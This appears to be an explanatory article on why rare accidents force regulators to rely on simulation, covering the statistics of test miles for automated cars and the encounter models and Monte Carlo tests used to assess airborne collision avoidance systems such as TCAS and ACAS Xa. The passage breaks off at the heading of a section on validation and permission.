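# Simulation results as accepted safety evidence in automated driving and aviation

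## Why road and flight tests alone cannot show that a system is safe

Serious accidents are so rare that no test fleet can drive or fly far enough to measure how often they happen. This is the main reason regulators also need computer simulation to judge whether a new aircraft system or self-driving car is safe enough to enter service. Aviation authorities have accepted simulation results for decades, notably for the equipment that warns pilots of an impending collision. Vehicle regulators have more recently begun to accept them for automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Both set requirements for the simulations and still want tests of the real machine.

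### The arithmetic of rare accidents

If a test fleet drives n miles without a fatal accident, the true rate of fatal accidents may still be above zero, because a dangerous system can have a lucky run, but the clean record sets an upper limit on that rate. If the chance of a fatal accident in any one mile is p, and the miles are independent, the chance of n clean miles is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 per cent when n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For very small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists also use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown. If 3,000 patients have no case, the risk could still be as high as one in 1,000.

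The "95 per cent" attached to such a bound means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the test would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out. People often misread it as a 95 per cent probability that the system is safe.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the US research institute RAND Corporation, is the best-known application to cars. It estimates how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the fleet would have to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25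 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died, the fleet would need to drive roughly 435 million miles to support the same claim.

The figure of 275 million miles is the lowest requirement, because it supports only the claim that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to estimate the fleet's rate to within 20 per cent, and to show that the fleet is 20 per cent better than human drivers. For that last claim, they required an 80 per cent chance that the test would detect the improvement if it was real.

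| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

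A determined company can drive enough miles to measure how often its cars crash or cause injuries, but not how often they cause deaths, at least before the cars go on sale. The closer the cars' death rate is to that of human drivers, the more miles it takes to show a difference. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles to show. The human death rate also changes over time, though not enough to matter here. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, which would change the 275 million miles to between 215 and 270 million. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, in a service already open to the public, and the company still considers that too few for a statistically significant result on deaths.

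The target in aviation is harder to meet, because certification rules for large transport aircraft use figures of around one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) notes that showing a fatality rate that low by direct testing takes a multiple of a billion hours. By the rule of three, it takes three billion hours, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

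### What a test mile is worth

All these figures assume that the system stays the same throughout testing. Zhao and colleagues note that a constant failure rate suits a "finalised" vehicle in unchanging surroundings. But developers rewrite the software during testing, often because of what they find.

Suppose a fleet does complete 275 million clean miles, but over eleven software releases of 25 million miles each. For the last release alone, the one customers will ride in, the bound is 3 divided by 25 million, or 12 deaths per 100 million miles. That is eleven times the human rate. Pooling all the releases gives a much better number, but it is a bound on the average of ten retired versions and one current one. (Waymo pools its releases when it compares its crash record with that of human drivers, on the ground that splitting the miles would cost statistical power, and relies on a separate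 review to clear each new release.)

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a reliability claim only for the version of the system that drove them. On this view, each new version needs some road testing of its own, because it can be less reliable than the last even if the long-term trend is improvement. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, cite work that uses a more lenient method, counting miles driven by older versions as evidence for the new one on the assumption that the update was an improvement. This is a strong assumption, since one purpose of testing is to find out whether the update introduced a new fault.

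Where the fleet drove also matters. Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer intends it to work. One company's ODD might cover city streets below 45 miles per hour in any weather except snow. A fleet can accumulate many miles on quiet, dry streets and rarely encounter the riskier conditions in that domain. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) lists such "easy" miles among the reasons to distrust a mileage total, along with software changes during the test campaign.

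Road tests can also rely on simulation. A trained driver usually sits at the wheel and takes over when a crash looks likely, so nobody can observe what the car would have done otherwise. Analysts have to estimate this with a model. Salako and Muhammad discuss the same difficulty for an automatic monitor that overrides the driving software: a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary, and any estimate of what would have happened without it depends on the model used.

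An assessor can require fewer test miles by taking into account what is already known about the system. Zhao and colleagues do this with a cautious form of Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior degree of confidence and revises it as data arrive. The assessor states only as much of the prior as the evidence supports, and the method assumes the least favourable complete prior that fits it. For example, if the assessor is 90 per cent confident before any road test that the car's death rate is at least a hundred times lower than the human one, the car must drive about 69 million miles without a death to reach a 95 per cent probability that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The classical calculation required 275 million. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from simulations, among other things, in which case the case for fewer miles depends on how far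 the simulations can be trusted.

### Three uses of simulation

A simulation of driving or flight runs the system under test inside a combined model of the surroundings, the other traffic, the sensors and the vehicle's motion. The system under test is the one whose safety must be shown, such as the driving software or the logic that issues climb instructions to pilots.

In an open-loop simulation, the surroundings do not respond to what the system being tested does. For example, an engineer might feed driving software a recorded video of a cyclist swerving. The software brakes, but the next frame still shows the street as filmed from the original car, which never slowed down. In a closed-loop simulation, braking changes the car's position, the next image shows the cyclist from there, and the simulated cyclist may react as well. Open-loop tests are cheap and use real data, but they cannot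 show how a chain of actions and reactions would have ended. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, reports that the two kinds of simulation can also give different results about which inputs cause failures.

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. Engineers look for it with two kinds of check. Verification checks that the programmers implemented the model correctly, and validation checks that the model matches the real world well enough for its intended use. For example, the textbook equation for braking gives a stopping distance of 29 metres for a car at 20 metres per second with a friction coefficient of 0.7. If the program also gives 29 metres, it passes verification. If a real car takes 41 metres to stop on the wet road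 that the model is supposed to represent, the model fails validation, even though the programmers implemented the equation correctly.

How well is well enough? That depends on what the result is for, and people use simulation for at least three different things.

The least demanding use of simulation is finding faults. An engineer runs the software through thousands of awkward situations and examines each failure by reading the code and perhaps repeating the situation on a test track. The simulator can be fairly crude because the engineer checks every finding. Lambertenghi and colleagues call a failure that does not recur in reality a false alarm, which wastes engineering time. The opposite error, false confidence, arises when the simulated world is less demanding than the real one and real failures never show up. A fault search is therefore useful when it finds something, but a developer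 who offers a search that found nothing as evidence of safety must meet a much higher standard of proof.

Engineers can compare flying with and without a collision avoidance system by simulating the same close approaches both ways and dividing one count of collisions by the other. The close approaches come from encounter models, which are statistical models fitted to radar data. If the simulation produces close approaches twice as often as they occur in the real sky, both counts double and the ratio stays the same. But the ratio can be wrong if the simulation has the wrong mix of situations. For example, a system might prevent 95 per cent of collisions between aircraft in steady flight, but only half of those in which one aircraft turns late. If late turns account for a tenth of the collisions that would occur without the system, 9.5 per cent of all collisions remain. In a model where late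 turns account for only a fiftieth, 5.9 per cent remain, and the system looks better than it is. A comparison therefore needs the right proportions of situations and a realistic response from both systems, but it doesn't need the right total number of close approaches.

Estimating an absolute accident rate leaves no such room. The rate is a sum, f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …, in which each f is how often per mile a kind of dangerous situation arises and each p is the probability that it ends in a fatal accident. The sum has to include every term, and each has to be right. If the modellers overlook one situation that arises once in 10 million miles and causes a death one time in ten, their estimate misses one death per 100 million miles, roughly the entire rate for human drivers.

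More computing does not make up for a situation that the simulator leaves out. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) describes the idea of testing driving software over tens of billions of miles in a virtual world, a total that road fleets cannot reach. Ten billion simulated miles without a death would give a low upper bound of 0.03 deaths per 100 million miles, but only for a world in which the overlooked situation never occurs. Checking the estimate directly would require a real accident rate, which the developer could not obtain on the road.

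Validation then has to check parts of the simulation separately, such as braking distances, sensor signals and the behaviour of other drivers. It is uncertain how far these separate checks show that the simulation as a whole is valid. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies and found that only 61 report measurements in more than one of four categories, namely sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. They also warn that making one part of a simulation more realistic does not by itself establish that simulated and physical tests would lead to the same verdict.

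### How a simulated result reaches an authority

An authority rarely sees a simulation result in isolation. The result is often part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a company might claim that its driverless taxi is acceptably safe on the streets of Phoenix by day. It would split that claim into narrower ones, such as that the taxi stops for pedestrians and that it pulls over when a sensor fails, and support each with track tests, simulations and failure analyses. A reviewer can then ask which claim a simulation supports and whether the simulation is good enough for that claim.

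When an authority looks at such evidence depends on the legal system. The European Union uses type approval, which means a manufacturer needs an authority's permission before it may sell a vehicle type. In the United States, manufacturers self-certify: they declare that their vehicles meet the federal standards and can then start selling them, and the regulator steps in later if it finds a defect. For automated driving, that declaration covered very little when Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) examined it. The federal standards did not address automated driving systems, so a car that drove itself into a wall could be "completely compliant and still unsafe".

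Under either arrangement, an official or a company eventually has to decide whether to accept a simulated result when road or flight tests cannot provide a real one. Aviation authorities have the longest record of deciding when this is acceptable. The same question now applies to large populations of interacting AI agents, whose rare failures are at least as hard to measure in advance.

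## Statistical models of aircraft encounters

An airborne collision avoidance system acts in roughly the last minute before two aircraft would meet, when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep them apart. Real collisions are too rare for engineers to measure the system's value by waiting for them. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the current rate for jet transports at about one mid-air collision every 650 million flight hours. Near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, are also too rare to supply the millions of cases a test needs.

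Encounter models are fitted to recorded flights, and a computer can draw any number of new close approaches from them. Engineers use these approaches in Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability by running many random cases and counting the outcomes.

### Turning radar tracks into counts

Many later studies build on a model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre, developed for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes how the laboratory built the model from nine months of data from more than 120 radars.

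Their software first ran a coarse search for pairs of aircraft so close that a collision avoidance system might have to intervene, and found 5,156,995. Stricter tests of closeness and data quality reduced these to 943,386. The team then dropped pairs in which neither aircraft appeared to be under air traffic control, because a separate model covers those, leaving 599,794. Finally, it removed pairs that were probably close on purpose: 125,003 in formation flight, 10,940 on approach to parallel runways and 51,984 in airspace set aside for special uses such as military exercises. The team built the model from the remaining 411,867 pairs.

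Raw radar tracks are too coarse to use directly. A radar detects each aircraft only once every 5 to 12 seconds, and transponders, the onboard radios that reply to radar signals, report altitude in steps of 100 feet. The team therefore deleted impossible jumps, smoothed the rest and interpolated a position for every second.

The software extracted sixteen variables from each cleaned pair of tracks. Two describe the location: the altitude layer and the class of airspace. Five more for each aircraft give its category (under visual flight rules or using a code assigned by a controller), airspeed, acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate. The last four describe the geometry at closest approach: the angle between the two headings, the bearing of one aircraft from the other, and the horizontal and vertical miss distances. Vertical rate and turn rate can change every second, while the other variables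 keep one value for the whole encounter, which normally runs from 40 seconds before the closest approach to 10 seconds after it.

The team then sorted continuous values into ranges. Vertical rate, for example, has nine ranges, including a climb of 400 to 1,000 feet per minute. After that, fitting the model mostly means counting how often each range occurs and how often an aircraft moves from one range to another.

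### A network in place of a giant table

The modellers treat flight as a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next second depend only on the present one. Estimating these probabilities by counting transitions in radar data works only if there are more observations than probabilities to estimate. With nine ranges each for the vertical rate and turn rate of two aircraft, there are 9⁴, or 6,561, possible states. A complete transition table needs 6,561 × 6,560 probabilities, and a separate table for each of five altitude layers brings the total to about 215 million. The radar data contain only about 20 million one-second steps.

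A Bayesian network avoids most of this. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a probability table that depends only on the variables with arrows pointing to it. In a dynamic Bayesian network, some arrows run from one time step to the next. In Lincoln's version, an aircraft's next vertical rate depends on its altitude layer and current vertical rate. That table has 5 × 9 rows of nine probabilities. Each row must sum to one, so only eight of its probabilities are free, which gives 360 free probabilities in the table. The next turn rate depends on the altitude layer, the current turn rate and the new vertical rate, so its table has 5 × 9 × 9 × 8, or 3,240, free probabilities. The total for two aircraft is 7,200.

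Builders of earlier models largely chose the dependencies between variables by engineering judgement. The Lincoln team instead scored candidate networks by how likely each was to have produced the radar data, using a measure that also discourages complexity the data cannot support. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, a companion article (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008), gives the results for the model of aircraft outside air traffic control. A network with no dependencies needed 16 parameters, a fully connected one needed 7,651,840, and the one with the best score needed 9,296.

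Each arrow missing from the network is an assumption about how aircraft behave. The 2008 model for controlled traffic has no arrows between the two aircraft in its second-by-second network, so although they start with related speeds and vertical rates, neither one's later manoeuvres affect the other's.

### Drawing a new encounter

As an invented example, suppose an aircraft in the lowest altitude layer is climbing at 400 to 1,000 feet per minute, and the records contain 991 seconds that began this way. One second later, the aircraft was still in the same range in 960 cases, had levelled off in 25, and was climbing at 1,000 to 2,000 feet per minute in 6. It was never in any of the other six ranges.

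The Lincoln method adds one to every count, so the total becomes 1,000 and the probabilities are 96.1 per cent for staying, 2.6 for levelling off, 0.7 for the steeper climb and 0.1 for each of the six other ranges. The computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.961, the aircraft stays in its range; from there to 0.987 it levels off, and from there to 0.994 it climbs more steeply. A draw of 0.975 makes it level off. A draw of 0.990 would make it climb more steeply, at a rate the computer picks at random between 1,000 and 2,000 feet per minute, say 1,340.

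The model then draws the turn rate from the row that matches the new vertical rate, and does the same for the other aircraft before moving on to the next second. The ones added to the counts give unrecorded manoeuvres a nonzero probability, but the 0.1 per cent comes from this modelling convention rather than from radar data.

To build an encounter from the sampled values, the software simulates each aircraft's flight path separately, then shifts and rotates the paths so that the aircraft pass at the sampled angle and miss distances. If the aircraft would begin too close together, which often happens when their courses are nearly parallel, the software starts the simulation earlier to give the collision avoidance system the warning time it would have had in reality.

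### With and without air traffic control

When both aircraft carry transponders and at least one is in contact with a controller, the controller has probably noticed the conflict and started to resolve it. Instructions to one pilot can make that aircraft's path depend on the other's, so modellers call these encounters correlated and have to base their models on pairs of aircraft that actually came close.

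Uncorrelated encounters have no such coordination. Two light aircraft may be flying under visual rules without help from a controller, or one aircraft may have no transponder. The modellers assume that such aircraft meet by chance, so they can learn from single tracks and pair them at random. This makes data much easier to find. Lincoln's first uncorrelated model used 74,000 flight hours from just two weeks of radar records. The team identified these flights by transponder code 1200, which US pilots flying under visual rules normally transmit.

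Those tracks also stand in for ordinary light aircraft without transponders, but not for gliders or balloons, which fly differently. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) models these mainly from more than 96,000 satellite-navigation tracks, many of which pilots had uploaded to hobby and competition websites. Its nine models include one for skydivers. Competition flights may not be typical, and one cannot estimate from voluntary uploads how many such aircraft are in the air at a given time. The models can therefore help compare two systems but cannot by themselves yield an accident rate.

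### From MITRE's model to CREME

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, built the first encounter model in 1984 to study the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners now carry. The model supported the US decision to make TCAS compulsory. Its aircraft could manoeuvre only vertically. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, and EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, later added horizontal motion. In the last model of that generation, finished in 2006, an aircraft could still make only one manoeuvre in each dimension. For example, it could level off from a climb but not then descend. The Lincoln team, however, often found several manoeuvres in a single real encounter.

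| Model | Data | Motion during an encounter |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE, 1984 | 12 radar sites, 1,683 encounters | Vertical only |
| ICAO and EUROCONTROL, 1990s to 2006 | 6 radar sites, 2,387 encounters | Three dimensions, one manoeuvre in each |
| Lincoln Laboratory (correlated), 2008 | More than 120 radars, 411,867 encounters | Three dimensions, can change every second |
| CREME, in use by 2022 | Over 12 million flight hours from six air traffic control providers | As in the Lincoln model, with aircraft performance classes |

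The mathematics of these models has changed little since 2008. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2023) attributes this partly to aviation standards bodies, which want models that reviewers can understand and trust when the results concern safety-critical equipment. A reviewer can look up any probability in a Bayesian network and see the counts it came from, which is much harder with a neural network.

CREME, the current European model, adapts Lincoln's method to European traffic. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes how it was used to assess ACAS Xa, the intended successor to TCAS. The data cover nine countries in 2015 and 2016, plus one day in 2018. One variant, used to estimate collision risk, generates only encounters with a horizontal miss distance below 500 feet. Another allows up to 5 nautical miles and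 is used to study how often pilots would receive alerts in everyday traffic. The choice of variant matters because, as *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) points out, encounters suited to testing last-minute avoidance may not suit tests of a system meant to keep aircraft further apart.

CREME also corrects for pilots' responses to TCAS, which the Lincoln team left in its data. Many recorded aircraft already carried TCAS, and some pilots were following its resolution advisories (RAs), the instructions to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. A model fitted to those tracks includes encounters that TCAS had already partly resolved, so simulated flight without TCAS may look safer than it would be. The Lincoln team could not tell from radar which aircraft had TCAS, and removing the responses manually was impractical for hundreds of thousands of encounters.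 It expected little bias, partly because US pilots responded to relatively few RAs. The CREME modellers removed the effect of an RA wherever the aircraft had transmitted a message reporting one. Responses without a recorded message presumably remain.

### Checking a model against the sky

One way to validate an encounter model is to compare its output with recorded data on a feature the model does not explicitly include. TCAS works differently when two aircraft cross in altitude, but the Lincoln model has no variable for such crossings. They made up 12.46 per cent of encounters in the radar data and 11.42 per cent of 10,000 generated encounters. Slow-closing encounters, which are harder for TCAS, made up 0.34 per cent of the recorded encounters and 0.56 per cent of the generated ones.

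Kochenderfer and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the model is realistic. That seems fair for crossings, where the model's share is only about a twelfth too low. Its share of slow-closing encounters is about two-thirds too high, which is too large a gap to be due to chance in a sample of 10,000. This error makes the test harder for TCAS, which is safer than making it easier, but it also shows that a model can match the common features of traffic well and a rare one less well.

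EUROCONTROL staff checked that CREME's encounters were operationally realistic, that their distributions resembled real ones, and that they gave safety results similar to those from a 2008 European model. Egis Avia, a French aviation consultancy, and Lincoln Laboratory then ran samples through their own collision avoidance simulators. Using separate simulators guards against a fault in EUROCONTROL's, but it offers weaker protection against a shared mistake in the modelling approach, because Egis Avia had helped develop the CREME software and Lincoln had designed the model CREME is based on.

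Agreement with the 2008 model is also hard to interpret, since EUROCONTROL replaced the older models because traffic had changed. Controllers at its Maastricht centre, which handles the upper airspace over four countries, reported more aircraft above 39,000 feet, slower descents by low-cost airlines and better conflict warnings on the ground. The number of navigation points in the centre's computer system had grown from about 2,000 to nearly 9,000.

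### When near-collisions are few and traffic changes

A safety study has to count near-collisions, but very few of the recorded encounters were near-collisions. The Lincoln team therefore discards the sampled miss distances and draws new ones that are mostly small. In its example, about 17 per cent of the encounters then become NMACs if nobody takes avoiding action. The team weights each result to correct for this overrepresentation, a technique known as importance sampling.

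The weights correct how often small miss distances occur, but not how aircraft behave when the miss distance is small. The second-by-second network has no arrow from miss distance to manoeuvres, so once an encounter has begun, an aircraft that will pass within 200 feet of another turns and levels off with the same probabilities as one that will pass a mile away. If late turns are unusually common in real near-collisions, the model will contain too few of them, and the comparison of risk with and without the system will be wrong. The crossing and slow-closing checks would not reveal this because they covered encounters of all kinds.

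Generating more encounters adds no information about real traffic, just as simulating more miles adds none for cars. For the ACAS Xa study, EUROCONTROL simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, but they all repeat patterns from the 12 million hours in the radar records.

Accurate radar records can also become outdated as traffic changes. In 2008, Kochenderfer and colleagues expected very light jets to fly more slowly than other traffic at high altitude, which would change closing speeds between aircraft. They proposed supplementing the model learned from radar with hypothetical models of these new aircraft, based on flight tests and planned routes, so part of the combined model would be a forecast. EUROCONTROL did not model future operations for its ACAS Xa study. It noted that traffic in 2022, after the pandemic, was at about the level of the recorded years, and recommended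 monitoring the system in service to catch risks that the encounters did not include.

### Aircraft and places missing from the records

If a class of aircraft is missing from the data, modellers can use a similar class as a substitute. Underhill and Weinert (2021), in *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes*, tested how well this works by generating a million trajectories from each of several models. They compared Lincoln's older radar-based model, which does not distinguish aircraft types, with newer models for particular types. Once under way, aircraft in the older model and helicopters overlapped by 88 per cent in acceleration, 93 per cent in vertical rate and 95 per cent in turn rate, but the overlap for the combination of altitude and airspace class was only 50 per cent. Helicopters manoeuvre much like light aeroplanes, but at lower altitudes.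 Multi-engine aeroplanes were a poor match on most combinations of variables, and Underhill and Weinert conclude that the models are not interchangeable.

The earlier correlated model also left out some places. It covered aircraft that met away from an airport or were only passing through, and had no variables for approach paths or the circuits that pilots fly around a runway. In *Correlated Bayesian Model of Aircraft Encounters in the Terminal Area* (2021), Weinert, Underhill and colleagues therefore built a model that places each aircraft relative to the runway. They trained one version on airport radar from 2015 and another on aircraft position broadcasts from 2019 and 2020, to see how much the data source changed the result. They wanted to test large drones near airports, but all the training data came from crewed aircraft, so a crewed aircraft on a straight approach or departure stands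 in for the drone.

In 2020 there was no public collection of routine small-drone flights beyond the operator's sight, so Weinert, Edwards and colleagues, in *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling*, generated plausible flights from maps. For example, a simulated inspection drone follows a railway or power line, and a surveillance drone flies over a golf course. Near a drone test site in New York State, an open-source map lacked many small streams and the state's own map lacked a major canal, but the team judged that either map offered enough variety of straight and curving paths. They also assumed that drones and crewed aircraft meet without coordination, and wanted that assumption checked once traffic management services for drones exist. Without recordings of real flights, nobody could check the generated flights against them.

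Developers still have to fill such gaps themselves. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) tests ways for Amazon's MK30 delivery drone to avoid other aircraft in 10,000 pairs of simulated encounters with helicopters, aeroplanes, ultralights and hot-air balloons. Lincoln's published balloon model lacked the accelerations and turn rates that the simulator needed, so the developers built their own. They could run an exact model of the drone's flight controller on typical delivery missions, so they did not need a statistical model of the drone.

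## Monte Carlo tests of airborne collision avoidance systems

Once engineers have a set of encounters, they can simulate each one with and without a collision avoidance system and count how many end in NMACs. This fast-time simulation runs faster than real time and uses a model of pilot behaviour in place of pilots.

### One encounter, second by second

EUROCONTROL's simulator for Monte Carlo tests of airborne collision avoidance systems is CAVEAT, which the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the software company everis built. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) describes CAVEAT's models.

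Each run starts with two flight paths that lead to a close approach. Every second, CAVEAT calculates what the onboard instruments would show, including their errors. At 12,000 feet, each altimeter has a fixed error with a standard deviation of about 54 feet, plus about 5 feet of jitter. The measured distance to the other aircraft has a fixed error of around 125 feet, plus 50 feet of jitter, and the measured bearing is typically wrong by 12 to 18 degrees.

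The avoidance software then processes these readings as it would in flight. It tracks the other aircraft, estimates whether there is a risk of collision and may issue an RA. If both aircraft carry a system, the systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

Next, a pilot model simulates the response to the RA. The standard pilot defined by ICAO waits 5 seconds, then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g until climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. For later RAs in the same encounter, the delay is 2.5 seconds. The simulator moves both aircraft and begins the next second from their new positions, so one pilot's manoeuvre can prompt a further RA in either aircraft.

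Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives a climb RA 25 seconds before the closest approach. The pilot does nothing for 5 seconds, takes about 3 more to reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), and holds it for the remaining 17. The aircraft ends up about 460 feet higher than if it had stayed level. If the other pilot descends in the same way, the two maneuvers together add about 920 feet of vertical separation. A pilot who waits 10 seconds instead of 5 climbs 125 feet less.

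In one of Stroeve's examples, an aircraft climbing in a right turn meets a level aircraft turning left. Without an avoidance system, they pass 16 feet apart vertically and 79 feet horizontally. TCAS issues its first RAs only about 5 seconds before the closest approach, too late for a standard pilot to maneuver. ACAS Xa issues a level-off RA to the climbing aircraft 27 seconds before the closest approach, and after further RAs the two pass 456 feet apart.

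### The risk ratio

A collision avoidance system can fail in two ways. It can leave an NMAC unresolved, or it can induce one by steering an aircraft into a conflict that would not otherwise have occurred. The risk ratio counts both:

risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC without it) = (unresolved + induced) / (NMACs without the system)

If a set of encounters produces 1,000 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) without the system and 100 with it, of which 80 are unresolved and 20 induced, the risk ratio is 100/1,000, or 0.1. To find induced NMACs, the test set must include encounters that would have ended safely without the system.

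To correct for deliberately oversampled encounters, engineers give each simulated encounter the weight p/q, where p is its type's share of real encounters and q is its type's share of simulated ones. If low-altitude encounters make up a tenth of real encounters but half of simulated ones, each gets a weight of 0.1/0.5, or one fifth. The analyst then adds up the weights instead of counting cases.

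The standard error of a simulated count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count. For 100 NMACs, that is 10, so the ratio of 0.1 has a sampling error of about 10 per cent and a 95 per cent interval from about 0.08 to 0.12. Halving the error takes four times as many encounters. Uneven weights increase the error. If one of the 100 NMACs has a weight of 50 and the others each have a weight of 1, the estimate is only about as precise as one based on nine equally weighted NMACs.

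Comparing two systems takes far fewer simulated encounters when both fly the same ones. Suppose one system has near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in 100 encounters and the other in 84. If they flew different encounters, the difference of 16 would have a standard error of about 14 and could easily be due to chance. If they flew the same encounters and both had NMACs in 80 of them, then only the first system failed in 20 encounters and only the second failed in 4. If the systems were equally good, a split at least that favourable to the second would occur less than once in a thousand tests.

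Some comparisons still require too many encounters to be practical. EUROCONTROL calculated that it would take about 420 million encounters to confirm an expected difference between ACAS Xa and TCAS above 30,000 feet, where both systems leave almost no near mid-air collisions (NMACs).

### The European test of ACAS Xa

In a 2022 validation study, EUROCONTROL compared a revised version of ACAS Xa with TCAS II version 7.1, which Europe made compulsory after the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen. It looked for measures on which the new system did significantly worse, using criteria from a list that SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, had written in 2015.

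For the safety results, the team simulated 9 million encounters from the CREME model, in four altitude bands. After weighting, these contained 3,835 NMACs without any avoidance system, equivalent to more than a thousand years of European traffic, or about thirty billion flight hours. The team ran the encounters under different assumptions about equipment, sensor noise and pilots, which made 140 million combinations and took about three months to simulate on cloud computers. To measure how often pilots would receive RAs, the team used recorded radar encounters and added model encounters where there were too few recordings.

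| Measure | TCAS II version 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, all airspace, pilots comply | 4.9% | 4.2%, or 3.7% if the other aircraft broadcasts its position |
| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped, one pilot does not comply | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Risk ratio, both equipped, 5,000 to 13,500 feet, pilots comply | 0.36% | 0.46%, or 0.40% with broadcasts |
| RAs in 12 million recorded flight hours | 1,624 | 638 |
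| Very close recorded encounters without a corrective RA, out of 86 | 2 | 13 |

When pilots comply with advisories, the risk is 16 to 24 per cent lower with ACAS Xa than with TCAS. The reduction is 24 per cent when the other aircraft sends ADS-B messages, which report its position from satellite navigation. When one of two pilots does not comply, the risk is about 47 per cent lower with ACAS Xa than with TCAS.

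Nearly all the remaining risk comes from encounters with aircraft that have no avoidance system. If both aircraft are equipped and both pilots comply, only about 4 of 2,280 NMACs remain with either system, and the study found no significant difference between the two over the whole airspace. By subtraction, roughly 12 per cent of the NMACs with unequipped aircraft remain when TCAS is used.

The 60 per cent fall in RAs matters for safety too, because pilots who receive many unnecessary alerts may start to ignore them. Most of the alerts that controllers and pilots find unhelpful occur when an aircraft levels off as planned, 1,000 feet from another. When one aircraft was levelling off and the other was already level, ACAS Xa issued 86 per cent fewer RAs. In the model encounters, however, the overall reduction was only 45 per cent.

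TCAS did better than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft were equipped. The team traced the difference to vertical chases, in which both aircraft climb or both descend. ACAS Xa sometimes told one aircraft to level off in a way that took it through the other's altitude, causing a near mid-air collision. The team can be more than 99 per cent confident that the difference is not due to chance in the simulation. But the difference is at most 0.1 percentage points, and EUROCONTROL itself considers differences of that size too small to interpret because the encounter model is not accurate enough.

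The report also argues that the better performance with uncooperative pilots outweighs this loss. ACAS Xa loses 0.1 points when both pilots comply and gains 1.8 when one does not, so it performs better overall if more than about one pilot in 18 fails to comply. Studies of real flights suggest that the share is higher. The argument is plausible, but the 1.8-point gain is an average over all altitudes and may not hold in this band.

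ACAS Xa also missed a criterion that SESAR had described as essential, issuing corrective RAs in only 85 per cent of very close encounters against a target of 95. The missing alerts were all in encounters where the aircraft converged very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no substantial increase in collision risk. Two industry working groups accepted this in exchange for fewer alerts overall. Of the ten essential criteria, ACAS Xa met seven at least in part, missed two at least in part, and showed no difference on one. EUROCONTROL treated the list as guidance because SESAR had written it for the system's development rather than its approval. It gave reasons for each exception, but a threshold is a weaker safeguard if assessors can reinterpret it after seeing the results.

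Simulated and recorded encounters gave opposite results for how far pilots would stray from their cleared altitude. ACAS Xa produced 39 per cent more deviations of over 300 feet than TCAS in encounters recorded by radar, but 24 per cent fewer in encounters generated by a model. EUROCONTROL trusted the radar result because a model can distort an encounter in more ways. The risk ratio could not be checked against the recordings because they contain too few near-collisions. The safety version of CREME is based on only 22,876 recorded encounters.

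### From validation to permission

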